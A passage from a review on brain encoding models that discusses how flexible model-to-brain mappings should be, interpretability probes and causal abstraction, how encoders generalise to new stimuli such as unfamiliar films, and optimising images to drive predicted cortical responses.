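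Ivanova and colleagues suggest that if two feature sets predict a region equally well, the one with the simpler mapping may be the better account. But a nonlinear encoder is usually both more complex and slightly more accurate, so researchers still have to judge how much extra accuracy justifies the extra complexity.

### Letting other brains set the limit

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose using data to decide which mappings to allow. Two animals of the same species have the same brain areas, but their neurons don't match one to one, so predicting one animal's responses from another's requires a mapping. Whatever mapping suffices for that, they argue, should also be allowed between a model and a brain. Thobani et al. define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses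 between animals as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of it. For instance, one-to-one matching is stricter than linear mapping because every such matching is also a linear mapping.

A good candidate must therefore do two things. It must predict responses in the same area of another animal, and it must not do nearly as well between different areas. Thobani and colleagues call the combination specificity and measure it with the silhouette score

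$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the average dissimilarity between one animal's responses in an area and other animals' responses in the same area, and $b$ the average dissimilarity to responses in other areas. Invented numbers show how a mapping can fail in either direction:

| Mapping | Same area, $a$ | Other areas, $b$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
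| About right | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Too flexible | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 |

The strict mapping keeps different areas apart, but it also makes the same area look different from one animal to the next.

Thobani and colleagues first tested candidates on artificial networks, where they could record every unit. They took a network model of mouse visual cortex, trained copies of it from different random starting weights, and treated each copy as an animal. Each unit sums its inputs and passes the result through a smooth activation function, $\text{softplus}(x) = \ln(1 + e^x)$, which maps strongly negative values to nearly zero and leaves large positive values almost unchanged.

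Ridge regression predicted one copy's outputs from another's only moderately well, but the sums before the activation function were close to linearly related between copies at every layer. The copies' responses diverged after each activation function and converged again at the next layer's sums.

Suppose a unit in one copy has summed input $x$, a unit in another copy has summed input $-x$, and both use a softplus activation function. When $x$ is −4, −2, 2 and 4, the first unit's outputs are about 0.02, 0.13, 2.13 and 4.02, and the second unit's are the same numbers in reverse order. The best straight line for predicting one unit's outputs from the other's explains only 73% of the variance, even though one input is just the negative of the other. Thobani and colleagues therefore designed the Zippering Transform, which inverts the activation function, applies a fitted linear mapping and then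 reapplies the activation function. It would predict the second unit's outputs exactly.

On the simulated networks, Zippering predicted the same layer much better than ridge regression did, and with higher specificity. Thobani and colleagues then trained a seven-layer network on a million response patterns to see how well any mapping could do. It predicted the same layer barely better than Zippering did, but it also predicted other layers too well, so its specificity was lower. The reason is probably the same as in the face and body example. Each layer of a network computes its responses from the layer before, and a seven-layer mapping is powerful enough to imitate that step. The drop in specificity was modest, and the seven-layer mapping was still slightly more specific than ridge regression.

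Soft matching, a stricter mapping that pairs up individual units while allowing for populations of different sizes, did worse than ridge regression in two ways. It predicted the same layer poorly in other copies of the network, and it gave neighbouring layers similarity scores no higher than those of some layers further apart.

The results on real brains were less clear. Thobani and colleagues used recordings from single neurons in 31 mice, covering six brain areas and 118 visual stimuli. Nobody knows the exact activation function of a real neuron, so they approximated it. Soft matching again predicted worst, ridge regression did much better, and the approximate Zippering did better still. In the human data, from the Natural Scenes Dataset, ridge regression predicted best between people and had the highest specificity, and Zippering came close. Thobani and colleagues suggest that voxels may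 be too coarse to show the effect of the activation function.

The 1,000 shared images in the fMRI data were too few to train a flexible network, so the evidence that a very flexible mapping blurs the differences between areas comes only from simulated networks. With fMRI, mappings stricter than ridge regression do worse, but researchers do not know whether a nonlinear mapping trained on enough images would confuse a face area with a place area.

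If a model is to count as another animal, the mapping should also work in both directions. Ridge regression from models to the human brain barely separated networks trained to place similar units near each other from networks without that constraint. Regression from the brain to the models separated them strongly, and networks with a moderate spatial constraint scored best. Only regression from the brain to the model can show that a layer has features the region lacks. But it also puts the voxels' noise into the predictors, which Thobani and colleagues have no correction for. A layer that varies along few dimensions is also easier to predict from any source, which may explain part of the difference.

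*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* turns this idea into a pass/fail test. Researchers use the same metric to measure the distance between every pair of brains and between the model and each brain. The model passes if the two sets of distances are statistically indistinguishable and the model's distances aren't systematically larger. On common datasets from monkey inferior temporal cortex and from people viewing natural images, models reach about 90% of the similarity between individuals, which leaves little room for improvement on those benchmarks. Models fall far short of that similarity in monkey dorsomedial frontal cortex.

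A very flexible mapping makes brains look alike, but it can also make the model look like the brains, so the model may pass because of the mapping. The proposal therefore recommends the strictest mapping class that suits the question, and cites Thobani and colleagues. A small sample can also make passing too easy. With three people, there are three distances between brains and three between the model and the brains. A two-sided rank-sum test can't give a p-value below 0.1 with so few distances, so even a very poor model would pass this part of the test at the usual 5% level. The second condition would have to rule it out, and the researcher chooses the statistic for that condition.

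### The same problem in AI interpretability

AI researchers met this problem when they began to use probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's internal activations. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs, the network may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned the distinction from its training examples.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They randomly assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels, which it kept wherever it appeared. Nothing in the language network can represent these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. They tested probes on ELMo, an early language network, and subtracted the accuracy on the random labels from the accuracy on the real ones. They call this difference selectivity, which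 is unrelated to a voxel's selectivity.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units restored much of the accuracy gap between the tasks with almost no loss of accuracy on the real one, which supports Ivanova and colleagues' view that complexity matters more than linearity as such. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but the gap between real and random labels was larger on the second, so the control could also change a conclusion about layers.

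The same check works for the face and body example. There are 14 ways to assign responses of 0 and 1 to the four kinds of picture, leaving out the two constant patterns. A small network can fit all 14 perfectly, so we learn nothing about the region from its score of 1. The linear mapping averages 2/3 over the 14, which is also its score for the region that needs both a face and a body, so it does no better there than it does on an average pattern.

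*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need baselines but objects that the random control task is unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random label never changes, so the best model for the control task memorises the labels. Researchers still use the idea, with controls suited to the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with early states, so one control gives every state at the same position the same random label. A second control shuffles the real labels within each position, and all 50 probes beat it.

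Words recur between training and test sentences, which makes a control task's random labels learnable, but an fMRI encoder's test images are new. A control task for encoders could instead assign a random response to each object category and measure how well the mapping predicts it for new images. If the mapping learned these invented responses as easily as a voxel's real ones, its success on the voxel would be weak evidence about how the layer represents what the voxel responds to.

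Other researchers hoped to avoid the problem by intervening on a network instead of only reading from it. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes a simple algorithm and tests whether the network implements it. For example, to complete "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a coin to", the algorithm might first work out whether the giver was named first or second, then output the other name. The researcher runs the network on this sentence, but replaces the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds the result of the first step with its value from a sentence where the giver was named first. The researcher then checks whether the output changes from "Anna" to "Ben".

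To find which part of the hidden state holds a variable, the researcher trains an alignment map, which re-describes the state so that one group of coordinates holds that variable. Researchers usually restrict the map to rotations or other linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a restriction any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under mild assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different hidden states. Each state then identifies its input, so an unrestricted map can assign it whatever value the algorithm would have at that point. After the researcher swaps in a value from another input, the map can translate the result into some hidden state that gives the required output.

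The proof shows only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also found maps by training. On the task with the two names, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because using only linear maps may miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly, but allowing any map makes the test uninformative. They know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) offers partial safeguards, such as changing several variables at once, but acknowledges that a sufficiently complex map could still pass.

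The maps did fail one test, with low accuracy when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to explore which mappings to allow. Researchers already test encoders partly in this way, by scoring them on new images, but those images are usually of the same kind as the training set.

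Linear maps don't guarantee a correct interpretation either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model in which one direction of the hidden state separates masculine from feminine subjects and another controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". The model never uses gender to choose the verb. But a linear map can combine the two directions, so that swapping in a feminine subject pushes the verb towards "are", and gender appears to control the verb in the test. They found such features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The earlier food and tableware example is similar, since the linear encoder there also drew on a feature that the voxel didn't use.

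### Putting the nonlinearity into named features

A researcher can also predict a nonlinear response by adding the product $f_1 f_2$ to the features and keeping the mapping linear. The weighted sum then scores 1 for both example regions, since the first response equals $f_1 f_2$ and the second equals $f_1 + f_2 - 2 f_1 f_2$. The score now depends on an explicit feature that the researcher can defend or test. Finding the right feature is hard, though, because a layer of 1,000 features has about half a million possible pairs.

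Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had an AI agent search for features by writing a program that computes them from images, without training any weights. A fixed procedure fits ridge regression from the features to the voxels and returns the score, and the agent then revises the program. After 600 rounds on a dataset of five people, the program had 865 lines and computed 9,996 features using 14 named operations, including Gabor filters, contour curvature, and surface shape as suggested by shading. One operation averages products of pairs of feature maps, much like $f_1 f_2$.

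They then froze the features and tested them on four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which the agent had not used. These are average correlations, not corrected for noise:

| Features | Early visual areas | Ventral visual areas |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's program | 0.443 | 0.317 |
| Best of seven classical feature sets | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| AlexNet | about the same as the program | 0.391 |

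In the early areas, the readable features explained as much variance as AlexNet. In the ventral areas, they explained about a third less than AlexNet, which is itself far from the best network available. Mehta and colleagues attribute the gap to the program's shallow design, since the agent combined known operations and didn't build deep hierarchies.

The products of feature maps accounted for about 3% of the predictions in the early areas and 10% in the fusiform face area. When Mehta and colleagues refitted the encoder without them, explained variance fell by 4.9% in the face area and did not fall in V1 to V3. This suggests that combinations matter more in the face area, but the evidence is thin. Even though the features are named, they are still so correlated that the 14 operations share 88 to 96% of what the model explains.

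Being able to read the features was most clearly useful when it exposed a mistake in the data. In an experiment with people listening to stories, the agent's score jumped in one step from 0.067 to 0.104, above the 0.079 of the language model GPT-2 XL. Mehta and colleagues read the new features and saw that they encoded only a word's position in the story. The signal started high and ended low in every scan, whatever the story was about. A nonlinear network with access to each word's position could have learned the same pattern, and its higher score would have looked like progress.

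In *Prototypes of the Mind*, Chen, Ahn and Tsao (2026) let a network learn the features, then named them afterwards. Their encoder describes each part of a picture as a mixture of at most 128 of 1,000 learned patterns, called prototypes. People can recognise many prototypes, such as faces, zebras or tennis, from the pictures that activate them most. A linear layer predicts the voxels from the prototypes. Over eight category-selective areas, the average correlation was 0.394, compared with 0.338 for a linear mapping from the original network features and 0.448 for the nonlinear attention encoder of Adeli and colleagues.

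Chen and colleagues report that the readable version reaches 88% of the nonlinear encoder's correlation, which means it explains about 23% less variance, though the two encoders also used different versions of the underlying vision network. The baseline of 0.338 may be weak. It reached 75% of the nonlinear encoder's correlation, whereas ridge regression reached about 95% across visual cortex in Adeli and colleagues' own comparison with their encoder.

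The prototype encoder is also not fully linear. Before the linear layer, an attention step uses the prototypes themselves to weight each part of the picture. Adding a face therefore changes both the face prototype's activation and the attention weights on the rest of the picture. A voxel's weight for the face prototype correctly describes its response to the pooled features, but it isn't enough to tell how the prediction would change if someone edited the picture.

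## Do encoders still predict when the stimuli are of a new kind?

Encoders usually predict worse, and sometimes much worse, on stimuli that differ in kind from those used to fit them. In a 2025 competition to predict brain responses to films, the winning encoder's average correlation fell by a third on unfamiliar films, and that of the organisers' simple baseline fell by more than half. The scores of encoders of monkey neurons fell by between a third and four-fifths when they were tested on kinds of pictures left out of the fitting, such as the most colourful ones.

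Every proxy has this problem, because researchers use a proxy when they have not scanned people looking at the stimuli they want to study. Those stimuli also tend to be unusual, such as edited photographs or generated images.

### What a random split leaves untested

Natural Scenes Dataset encoders are usually tested on photographs from the same collection as the training set, and *MindSimulator* (2025) tests its synthetic fMRI data the same way. The earlier encoder for food and tableware has a squared correlation of 0.97 with the voxel's responses on photographs like those it was fitted on, but 0.70 on pictures where food and tableware vary independently. A random split of the original photographs would not reveal this drop.

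A random split can also put responses from the same scan session in both the training and test sets. When Gifford and colleagues fitted and tested encoders on separate sessions of the Natural Scenes Dataset, the average noise-normalised score fell by 6.5 percentage points on ordinary photographs but by only 0.18 points on synthetic images. So part of the usual score seems to come from something that responses within a session share.

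The photographs are also less varied than their number suggests. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) used CLIP to turn the photographs' captions into numerical features and found that these form a limited number of clusters, which the training and test images share. They studied decoders that reconstruct the picture a person saw. Two recent methods, which feed decoded features into an image generator, gave good reconstructions on the Natural Scenes Dataset but much worse ones on a dataset whose training and test images were designed to share no categories. They turned even simple geometric shapes into realistic but wrong pictures. An older, simpler method worked on both datasets.

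The original researchers behind one of the two recent methods generated five images per test picture and showed the best match. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this selection with shuffled brain data, which contained no information about the pictures, and still got convincing images.

They call part of the problem "output dimension collapse": a regression fitted to clustered examples can only produce outputs in a narrow range around those examples. Their analysis is about decoding, but similar algebra applies to encoders. The ridge prediction for an image $s$ can also be written as

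$$\hat{y}_v(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(s)\, y_{vi}, \qquad a(s) = (XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} X f(s)$$

where $y_{vi}$ is voxel $v$'s response to training image $i$ and $f(s)$ holds the new image's features. If all voxels share one penalty, they also share the coefficients $a_i(s)$. The predicted pattern for a region is then always a blend of the patterns that the training photographs evoked. If a new picture evokes a pattern that no such blend can produce, the encoder will get it wrong.

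Clusters can also make a score misleading. Suppose a photograph's cluster, such as food or sport, accounts for 60% of a voxel's explainable variance. An encoder that predicts only each cluster's average response will have a noise-normalised score of 0.60 on a random split. If all the test photographs come from one cluster, it will predict the same response to each and explain none of the variance. In Shirakawa and colleagues' simulations, regression generalised better to new clusters as the number of training clusters grew.

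The network that supplies the features may also have been trained on pictures like the test images. *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (2025) raises this concern about CLIP, and it applies to encoders that use CLIP features as well as to decoders. A new photograph from the web may therefore be an easier test than a picture unlike any the network was trained on.

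### New kinds of image

Gifford and colleagues tested this directly by showing synthetic images to the same eight people who had viewed the original photographs, in the same scanner. The 284 images include noise patterns, spiral gratings, single words, line drawings and upside-down scenes. Linear encoders fitted to the photographs, using features from AlexNet, predicted responses to the synthetic images significantly worse than responses to photographs in both early and higher visual areas. Noisier data can't explain the drop, because the stimulus accounted for roughly 36 to 80% of the variance in single responses to the synthetic images, compared with 20 to 60% for the photographs.

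The ranking of the encoders also changed with the kind of image. On photographs, the AlexNet encoder predicted early visual areas better than one based on a vision transformer, and higher areas worse, with differences of at most 10 percentage points of explained variance. On the synthetic images, the transformer encoder predicted both better, by up to 25 points. A researcher who chose an encoder for V1 by its ordinary held-out score would have picked the one that generalised worse.

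Predictions were worse for images further from the training data. Gifford and colleagues placed all the brain responses on a two-dimensional map that keeps similar responses close together, and measured how far each class of synthetic image lay from the photographs. Across classes, the correlation between this distance and the encoder's score was −0.36. They also held out the most remote of 15 clusters of ordinary photographs. Scores on this cluster fell between those for typical photographs and those for synthetic images, so accuracy also drops for photographs unlike the rest.

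These results are strongest for the early visual areas. Gratings and noise barely drive the face or place areas, so the dataset tests encoders of those regions less well. The participants also did different tasks from those in the main experiment and saw each image for two seconds instead of three. Gifford and colleagues scored the encoders by correlation, which ignores a uniform change in the size of responses, but the task could have affected the scores in other ways.

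The distance on the map depends on measured brain responses to the new stimuli, which is a practical drawback for a proxy. Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, used a distance that needs only the images. They recorded responses to 8,233 natural images in seven monkeys, mostly from inferior temporal cortex, and fitted ridge regressions on features from eight networks. For each recording session, they held out the quarter of the images with the highest contrast, then did the same for hue, saturation, brightness and colour temperature. They compared the results with those from holding out a random quarter.

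Every encoder did worse on the images with extreme values. CLIP did best, keeping 66% of its random-split score on images with high colour temperature, and a vision transformer did worst, keeping 20% on highly saturated images. Part of the loss could arise because images with similar properties evoke more similar responses, which lowers a correlation even if the prediction errors are no larger. The images were still ordinary photographs of objects, people and animals, and the shifts were small compared with the change from photographs to gratings.

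Madan and colleagues then measured how far each test image was from the closest training image in a network's feature space. The average distance correlated at −0.45 with the score across all the splits. Someone using a proxy could calculate this distance for a new stimulus before trusting the prediction, but it would be a rough guide, since a correlation of that size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranked scores.

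### New levels and new films

A change of setting can matter more than the choice of features. Harel, Paugam and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Brain Encoding*, scanned five people for 84 hours in total as they played 22 levels of Super Mario Bros. They fitted three ridge encoders on 20 of the levels. One took its features from a network trained to play the game, one from an untrained copy of that network, and one from the console's memory.

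On new recordings of the familiar levels, all three encoders did about equally well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.3 in the best-predicted areas and the trained network slightly ahead. On the two levels left out of training, all three scored much lower. For most participants, this drop was larger than any difference between the encoders.

The console's memory does not obviously resemble a brain, yet it predicted brain responses in familiar levels almost as well as the trained network did. One likely reason is that a player meets much the same scenes each time through a level, so an encoder can learn the typical response at each point, which helps little in a new level.

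For films, the best evidence comes from the Algonauts challenge, a competition to predict fMRI responses. Gifford, Bersch and colleagues (*The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge*, 2025) designed it to reward generalisation. They provided about 65 hours of recordings from each of four people, who had watched six seasons of the sitcom *Friends*, three feature films and a nature documentary. Teams first tested their encoders on the seventh season of *Friends*, but the organisers ranked the teams only on six films of other kinds, whose nature they kept secret until the final week. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured responses, averaged over 1,000 brain parcels, the films and the participants.

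The organisers' linear baseline scored 0.20 on *Friends* and 0.09 on the unfamiliar films. The winner, *TRIBE*, scored 0.32 and 0.21. Squaring these correlations gives a rough idea of the variance explained, which fell by about 80% for the baseline and 55% for the winner. The winner's scores also varied between films:

| Test material | *TRIBE*'s average correlation |
|---|---|
| *Friends*, season 7 | 0.32 |
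| *Pulp Fiction* | 0.26 |
| *Princess Mononoke* (animated) | 0.24 |
| *Passe-partout* | 0.23 |
| *World of Tomorrow* (animated) | 0.19 |
| *Planet Earth* (nature documentary) | 0.19 |
| A silent Charlie Chaplin film | 0.17 |

These scores are not corrected for noise, so a film that evoked weaker or less reliable responses would score lower even with a perfect encoder. The general order still makes sense, since a feature film with dialogue is closer to the training material than a silent black-and-white film. During training, *TRIBE* randomly removed the video, sound or text so that the encoder would learn to work when some of them were missing, which probably helped it predict responses to Chaplin.

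### Do nonlinear encoders lose more?

Few studies have tested linear and nonlinear mappings on the same new kinds of stimuli. The image and video-game studies above fitted only linear mappings. The Algonauts challenge allows a comparison, because the fourth-placed team used a fully linear encoder. *Predicting Brain Responses To Natural Movies With Multimodal LLMs* (Torrico Villanueva, Tu and colleagues, 2025) took features from five pretrained networks, combined them with a weighted sum over a 67-second window, and mapped the result linearly to brain responses.

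| Encoder | *Friends* | Unfamiliar films | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline (linear) | 0.20 | 0.09 | 45% |
| Torrico Villanueva and colleagues, single model (linear) | 0.304 | 0.203 | 67% |
| *TRIBE*, 1,000 models combined (transformer) | 0.320 | 0.215 | 67% |

The linear encoder and the transformer lost the same proportion of their scores. The comparison isn't exact, because the linear encoder's *Friends* score comes from season 6, which the team had held out, and *TRIBE* averaged many models. Averaging also raised the linear team's score on the unfamiliar films, to 0.2085 in the competition and to 0.2117 with a larger set of models that they finished too late to enter. Scotti and Tripathy (2025), in *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners*, concluded that encoder design hardly mattered and that how teams combined their models decided the ranking. Both belong to the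 fourth-placed team, so they have some stake in this view, but the scores support it.

The choice of features affected generalisation even when the mapping was linear throughout. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues tested their encoder on a nature documentary left out of training. It kept 44% of its *Friends* score with features from a video network alone, and 63% with features from all five networks. But more features did not always help. On the Chaplin film, which has no dialogue, a version without language features averaged 0.18, above *TRIBE*'s 0.17. The team had noticed the problem with language features from the scores it got back.

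*TRIBE*'s own tests seem to favour the transformer more strongly, since removing it lowered the score from 0.31 to 0.23. But the held-out recordings were of the same kind as the training data, and the transformer was also the part of the model that combined information over time. The linear team's score on *Friends* rose from 0.20 to 0.28 when they added a weighted sum over nine scans, and to 0.30 with 45 scans. Much of what the transformer adds may therefore be temporal context, which a linear encoder can use too.

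It is unclear whether the same would hold for single voxels and still images. The challenge averaged the signal within parcels, which can hide nonlinear responses, and everyone used rich features from pretrained networks. A nonlinear mapping can also fail in more ways outside its training data. Suppose every training photograph shows both a face ($f_1 = 1$) and a body ($f_2 = 1$), or neither, and a voxel responds with 1 to the first kind and 0 to the second. A ridge encoder with a small penalty splits the weight equally between the two features and predicts 0.5 for a face alone. A network that computes $\max(0, f_1 + f_2 - 1)$ predicts 0, and one that computes $\max(f_1, f_2)$ predicts 1. All three fit the training photographs almost perfectly. If the voxel needs both features, the first network is right and the second is off by 1. The linear encoder is off by 0.5 whether the voxel needs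 both features or only one of them.

A nonlinear mapping can also generalise better if its structure suits the region. The attention encoder described earlier could attend to a face in a part of the picture where none appeared in training, which an encoder with fixed weights for each part can't do. None of the studies above tested this on scans of people looking at such pictures.

### New people and simulated experiments

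TRIBE v2, the larger successor to the competition winner, offers the most extensive evidence that an encoder can generalise. d'Ascoli and colleagues tested its group-average predictions on 695 new people who had watched films or listened to stories. They correlated the predictions with the group's average response and compared the result with how well each person's response matched the average of the others.

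In all four datasets, the prediction was closer to the group average than most individual recordings were. The gap was widest in the Human Connectome Project data, where 176 people watched films in a 7-tesla scanner. In that dataset, the prediction correlated with the group average at nearly 0.4, about twice the median person's correlation.

Part of this advantage comes from the noise in one person's recording, which a prediction doesn't have. If everyone shares the same underlying response and the median person's correlation with the others is 0.2, that shared response makes up about 4.5% of the variance in one person's recording. Averaging over 175 people removes most of the noise, so a perfect prediction would correlate with the average at about 0.94. This is a rough estimate because the true limit varies across the brain, but it suggests that a prediction that correlates with the average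 at 0.4 is much more useful than one more person's scan, though still far from perfect.

The people were new, but the stimuli were films and stories, as in training. To test a different kind of stimulus, d'Ascoli and colleagues simulated localiser scans with pictures from the Individual Brain Charting dataset, in which volunteers did many standard tasks. TRIBE v2 received each picture as a one-second video, one every eight seconds. For each picture category, they took the predicted response five seconds after the picture appeared and subtracted the average for the other categories.

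The predicted maps identified the fusiform face area, the parahippocampal place area, the extrastriate body area and the visual word form area. d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged the predicted and measured values within each of 360 cortical parcels and found that the two sets of averages were significantly correlated. Simulated language experiments also gave the expected results. Speech activated language areas more than other sounds did, sentences produced a more left-sided response than lists of words, and descriptions of emotional pain activated some areas more strongly than descriptions of physical pain did.

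This is good evidence that TRIBE v2 learned more than the typical response to a film, since a still picture flashed for one second is quite unlike an episode of *Friends*. But the films are full of faces, bodies and places, so the pictures were new more in format than in content. For one speech experiment, the researchers could not get the original film, so they compared scenes with and without speech from the Algonauts dataset, which was part of TRIBE v2's training material. The measure of agreement is also lenient, because a correlation over 360 parcels can be high when only the broad layout is right, and it is weak evidence about individual voxels or the size of a response.

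Recovering known contrasts also doesn't show that a prediction about an unknown one would be right. The face and place areas are famous partly because their preferences are large and easy to reproduce. A new hypothesis will usually concern a smaller difference, and most new hypotheses are false. Suppose a researcher simulates 100 new contrasts, of which 10 produce a real effect in the brain. If the encoder detects 90% of the real effects and wrongly predicts an effect for 20% of the other contrasts, it will predict 9 real effects and 18 false ones. The localisers provide some evidence about the detection rate but much less about the false-positive rate, because d'Ascoli and colleagues chose contrasts with well-established effects. A better test would include contrasts for which careful experiments have found no difference.

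The food-selective component discussed earlier shows why this matters, since its encoder's prediction about food textures contradicts the only published measurement.

An encoder's design can also prevent it from predicting some effects. To keep the data manageable, TRIBE v2 averages its video features over the whole picture, which discards most of the information about where things are. D'Ascoli and colleagues expect this to reduce accuracy in the early visual areas. A simulated experiment comparing pictures on the left and right of the screen would probably fail to show the difference in brain responses, which is among the most reliable results in visual neuroscience.

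## Do stimuli optimised on an encoder drive the real region?

Stimuli optimised on an encoder usually drive the real region. In five studies that then scanned people, stimuli that an encoder had selected or helped create raised the response of most of the regions or voxels they targeted. But where researchers made the comparison, synthetic images did no better in the targeted region than the best photographs an encoder could find. Lowering a response has also proved harder than raising one.

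### Changing an image step by step

Activation maximisation starts with noise or a plain image and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the predicted response fastest. If $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $R$ is the set of voxels in the target region, one step is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, \nabla_x \Big[ \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{v \in R} \hat{y}_v(x_t) - \lambda P(x_t) \Big]$$

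where $\eta$ is the step size and $P$ is a regulariser, a penalty on images that look nothing like pictures. The gradient for one voxel passes through the network that supplies the features:

$$\nabla_x \hat{y}_v = \sum_j \frac{\partial \hat{y}_v}{\partial f_j}\, \nabla_x f_j(x)$$

With a linear mapping, $\partial \hat{y}_v/\partial f_j$ is the fitted weight $w_{vj}$, so the optimiser increases the same weighted sum of features throughout, whereas with a nonlinear mapping the weighting changes as the image changes. In both cases the features are nonlinear functions of the pixels, so the optimised image can end up very different from any photograph.

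An optimised image can also end up as texture that means nothing to a person. Suppose a prediction is a weighted sum of the 65,536 pixels of a 256 × 256 grey image, with every weight either 0.001 or −0.001 at random. Moving each pixel by 1% of its range, up or down according to the sign of its weight, raises the prediction by 65,536 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.66. A random change of the same size looks equally faint but typically moves the prediction by only 0.003. Researchers call the first kind of pattern adversarial.

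Regularisers make these patterns harder to find. If pixels in the example must change together in 4 × 4 blocks, most of the weights in a block cancel and the gain falls to about 0.13. Many researchers optimise the image's Fourier spectrum (the strengths of its coarse and fine stripes), which favours smooth patterns. They may also shift, crop and rotate the image slightly at every step, because a five-degree rotation disrupts a precise arrangement of pixels but leaves a face recognisable.

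A stronger remedy is an image generator, a network $G$ that turns a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic picture. The researcher sets $x = G(z)$ and optimises $z$, so every candidate is an image the generator can produce. The result is easier to recognise, but its content may come from the generator. Gu, Jamison and colleagues used a generator that could not produce readable text. Most of their images for a word-selective area showed things like speedometers, bottles and watches with illegible markings, so someone who saw only these images might think that the area prefers dials.

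### Seven regions of TRIBE v2

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, did without a generator for this reason. They optimised images on TRIBE v2, the nonlinear film encoder, for seven regions: V1 to V4, the motion area MT, the fusiform face area and the parahippocampal place area. The encoder takes video, so they repeated one grey still image for 64 frames and supplied no sound or text. For a target region $R$, they minimised

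$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{v \in R} \hat{y}_v + \beta\, \frac{1}{|\bar{R}|}\sum_{v \in \bar{R}} \hat{y}_v + \lambda \lVert S \rVert^2$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the rest of the cortex, $S$ is the image's Fourier spectrum and $\beta = 1$. The middle term subtracts the average predicted activity elsewhere. Without it, the optimiser tends to find images that raise many regions at once, because TRIBE v2's predictions for nearby regions are correlated. They ran 3,000 steps from each of five random starts per region, with the same settings for all seven.

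The images for V1 were dense fields of small edges and swirls, and the patterns grew larger and more organised towards V4. All five images for MT had streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph of a moving scene, though the optimiser could only produce still pictures. Every run for the face area produced eyes, noses and mouth outlines. The images for the place area contained only parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent chose not to call scenes.

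The optimised face image raised the predicted response of the face area to 0.34, where one unit is roughly one standard deviation of the signal. A photograph of a face reached 0.08, a line drawing of a face 0.04, and random noise −0.02. The comparison used only one photograph and one drawing, so the fourfold advantage over the photograph could be much smaller against the best of several thousand portraits. All four values are predictions from TRIBE v2. Nobody was scanned, so how the real face area would respond is unknown.

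The optimiser also used texture when it could. A colour version of the face image reached nearly the same prediction, 0.343, but had fine pink and teal patterns overlaid on the face. In another comparison, starting at low resolution and adding detail later made the image far more specific to the face area, where the predicted response rose from 3.6 to 13.3 times the average of the other regions. The image with the highest prediction was not clearly the most face-like. In their display of all 35 results, Bladon and Bent replaced one face panel with the clearest face they had ever obtained, which makes the method look slightly better than it is.

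Still, the faces are good evidence about the encoder, since no generator supplied them and the objective does not mention faces. The place area result, however, shows that an encoder can rank ordinary pictures sensibly and still give its highest prediction to an image unlike any scene. TRIBE v2's simulated localiser scans found that area correctly, but the image with the highest prediction for it shows no recognisable place. The lines in that image might be a simplified version of the walls and perspective cues that drive predictions for this area in other work, but only a scan could test this.

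### Images in the scanner

The strongest control so far has been achieved in monkeys. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) modelled V4 sites with an encoder built on a single layer of a deep network, then used it to synthesise images. These images pushed the firing of targeted sites beyond naturally occurring levels. They also gave some independent control over populations of sites, though Bashivan and colleagues describe this control as not yet perfect. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) have since tried to modulate chosen neurons in monkey inferior temporal cortex by altering natural images instead of building new ones.

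Three studies have tried something similar with fMRI in people. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart used the linear film encoder from the first section without a generator. They standardised each region's weights and subtracted the average over five regions, so that the optimisation favoured what distinguished a region from the others. They then scanned two people viewing the optimised stimuli.

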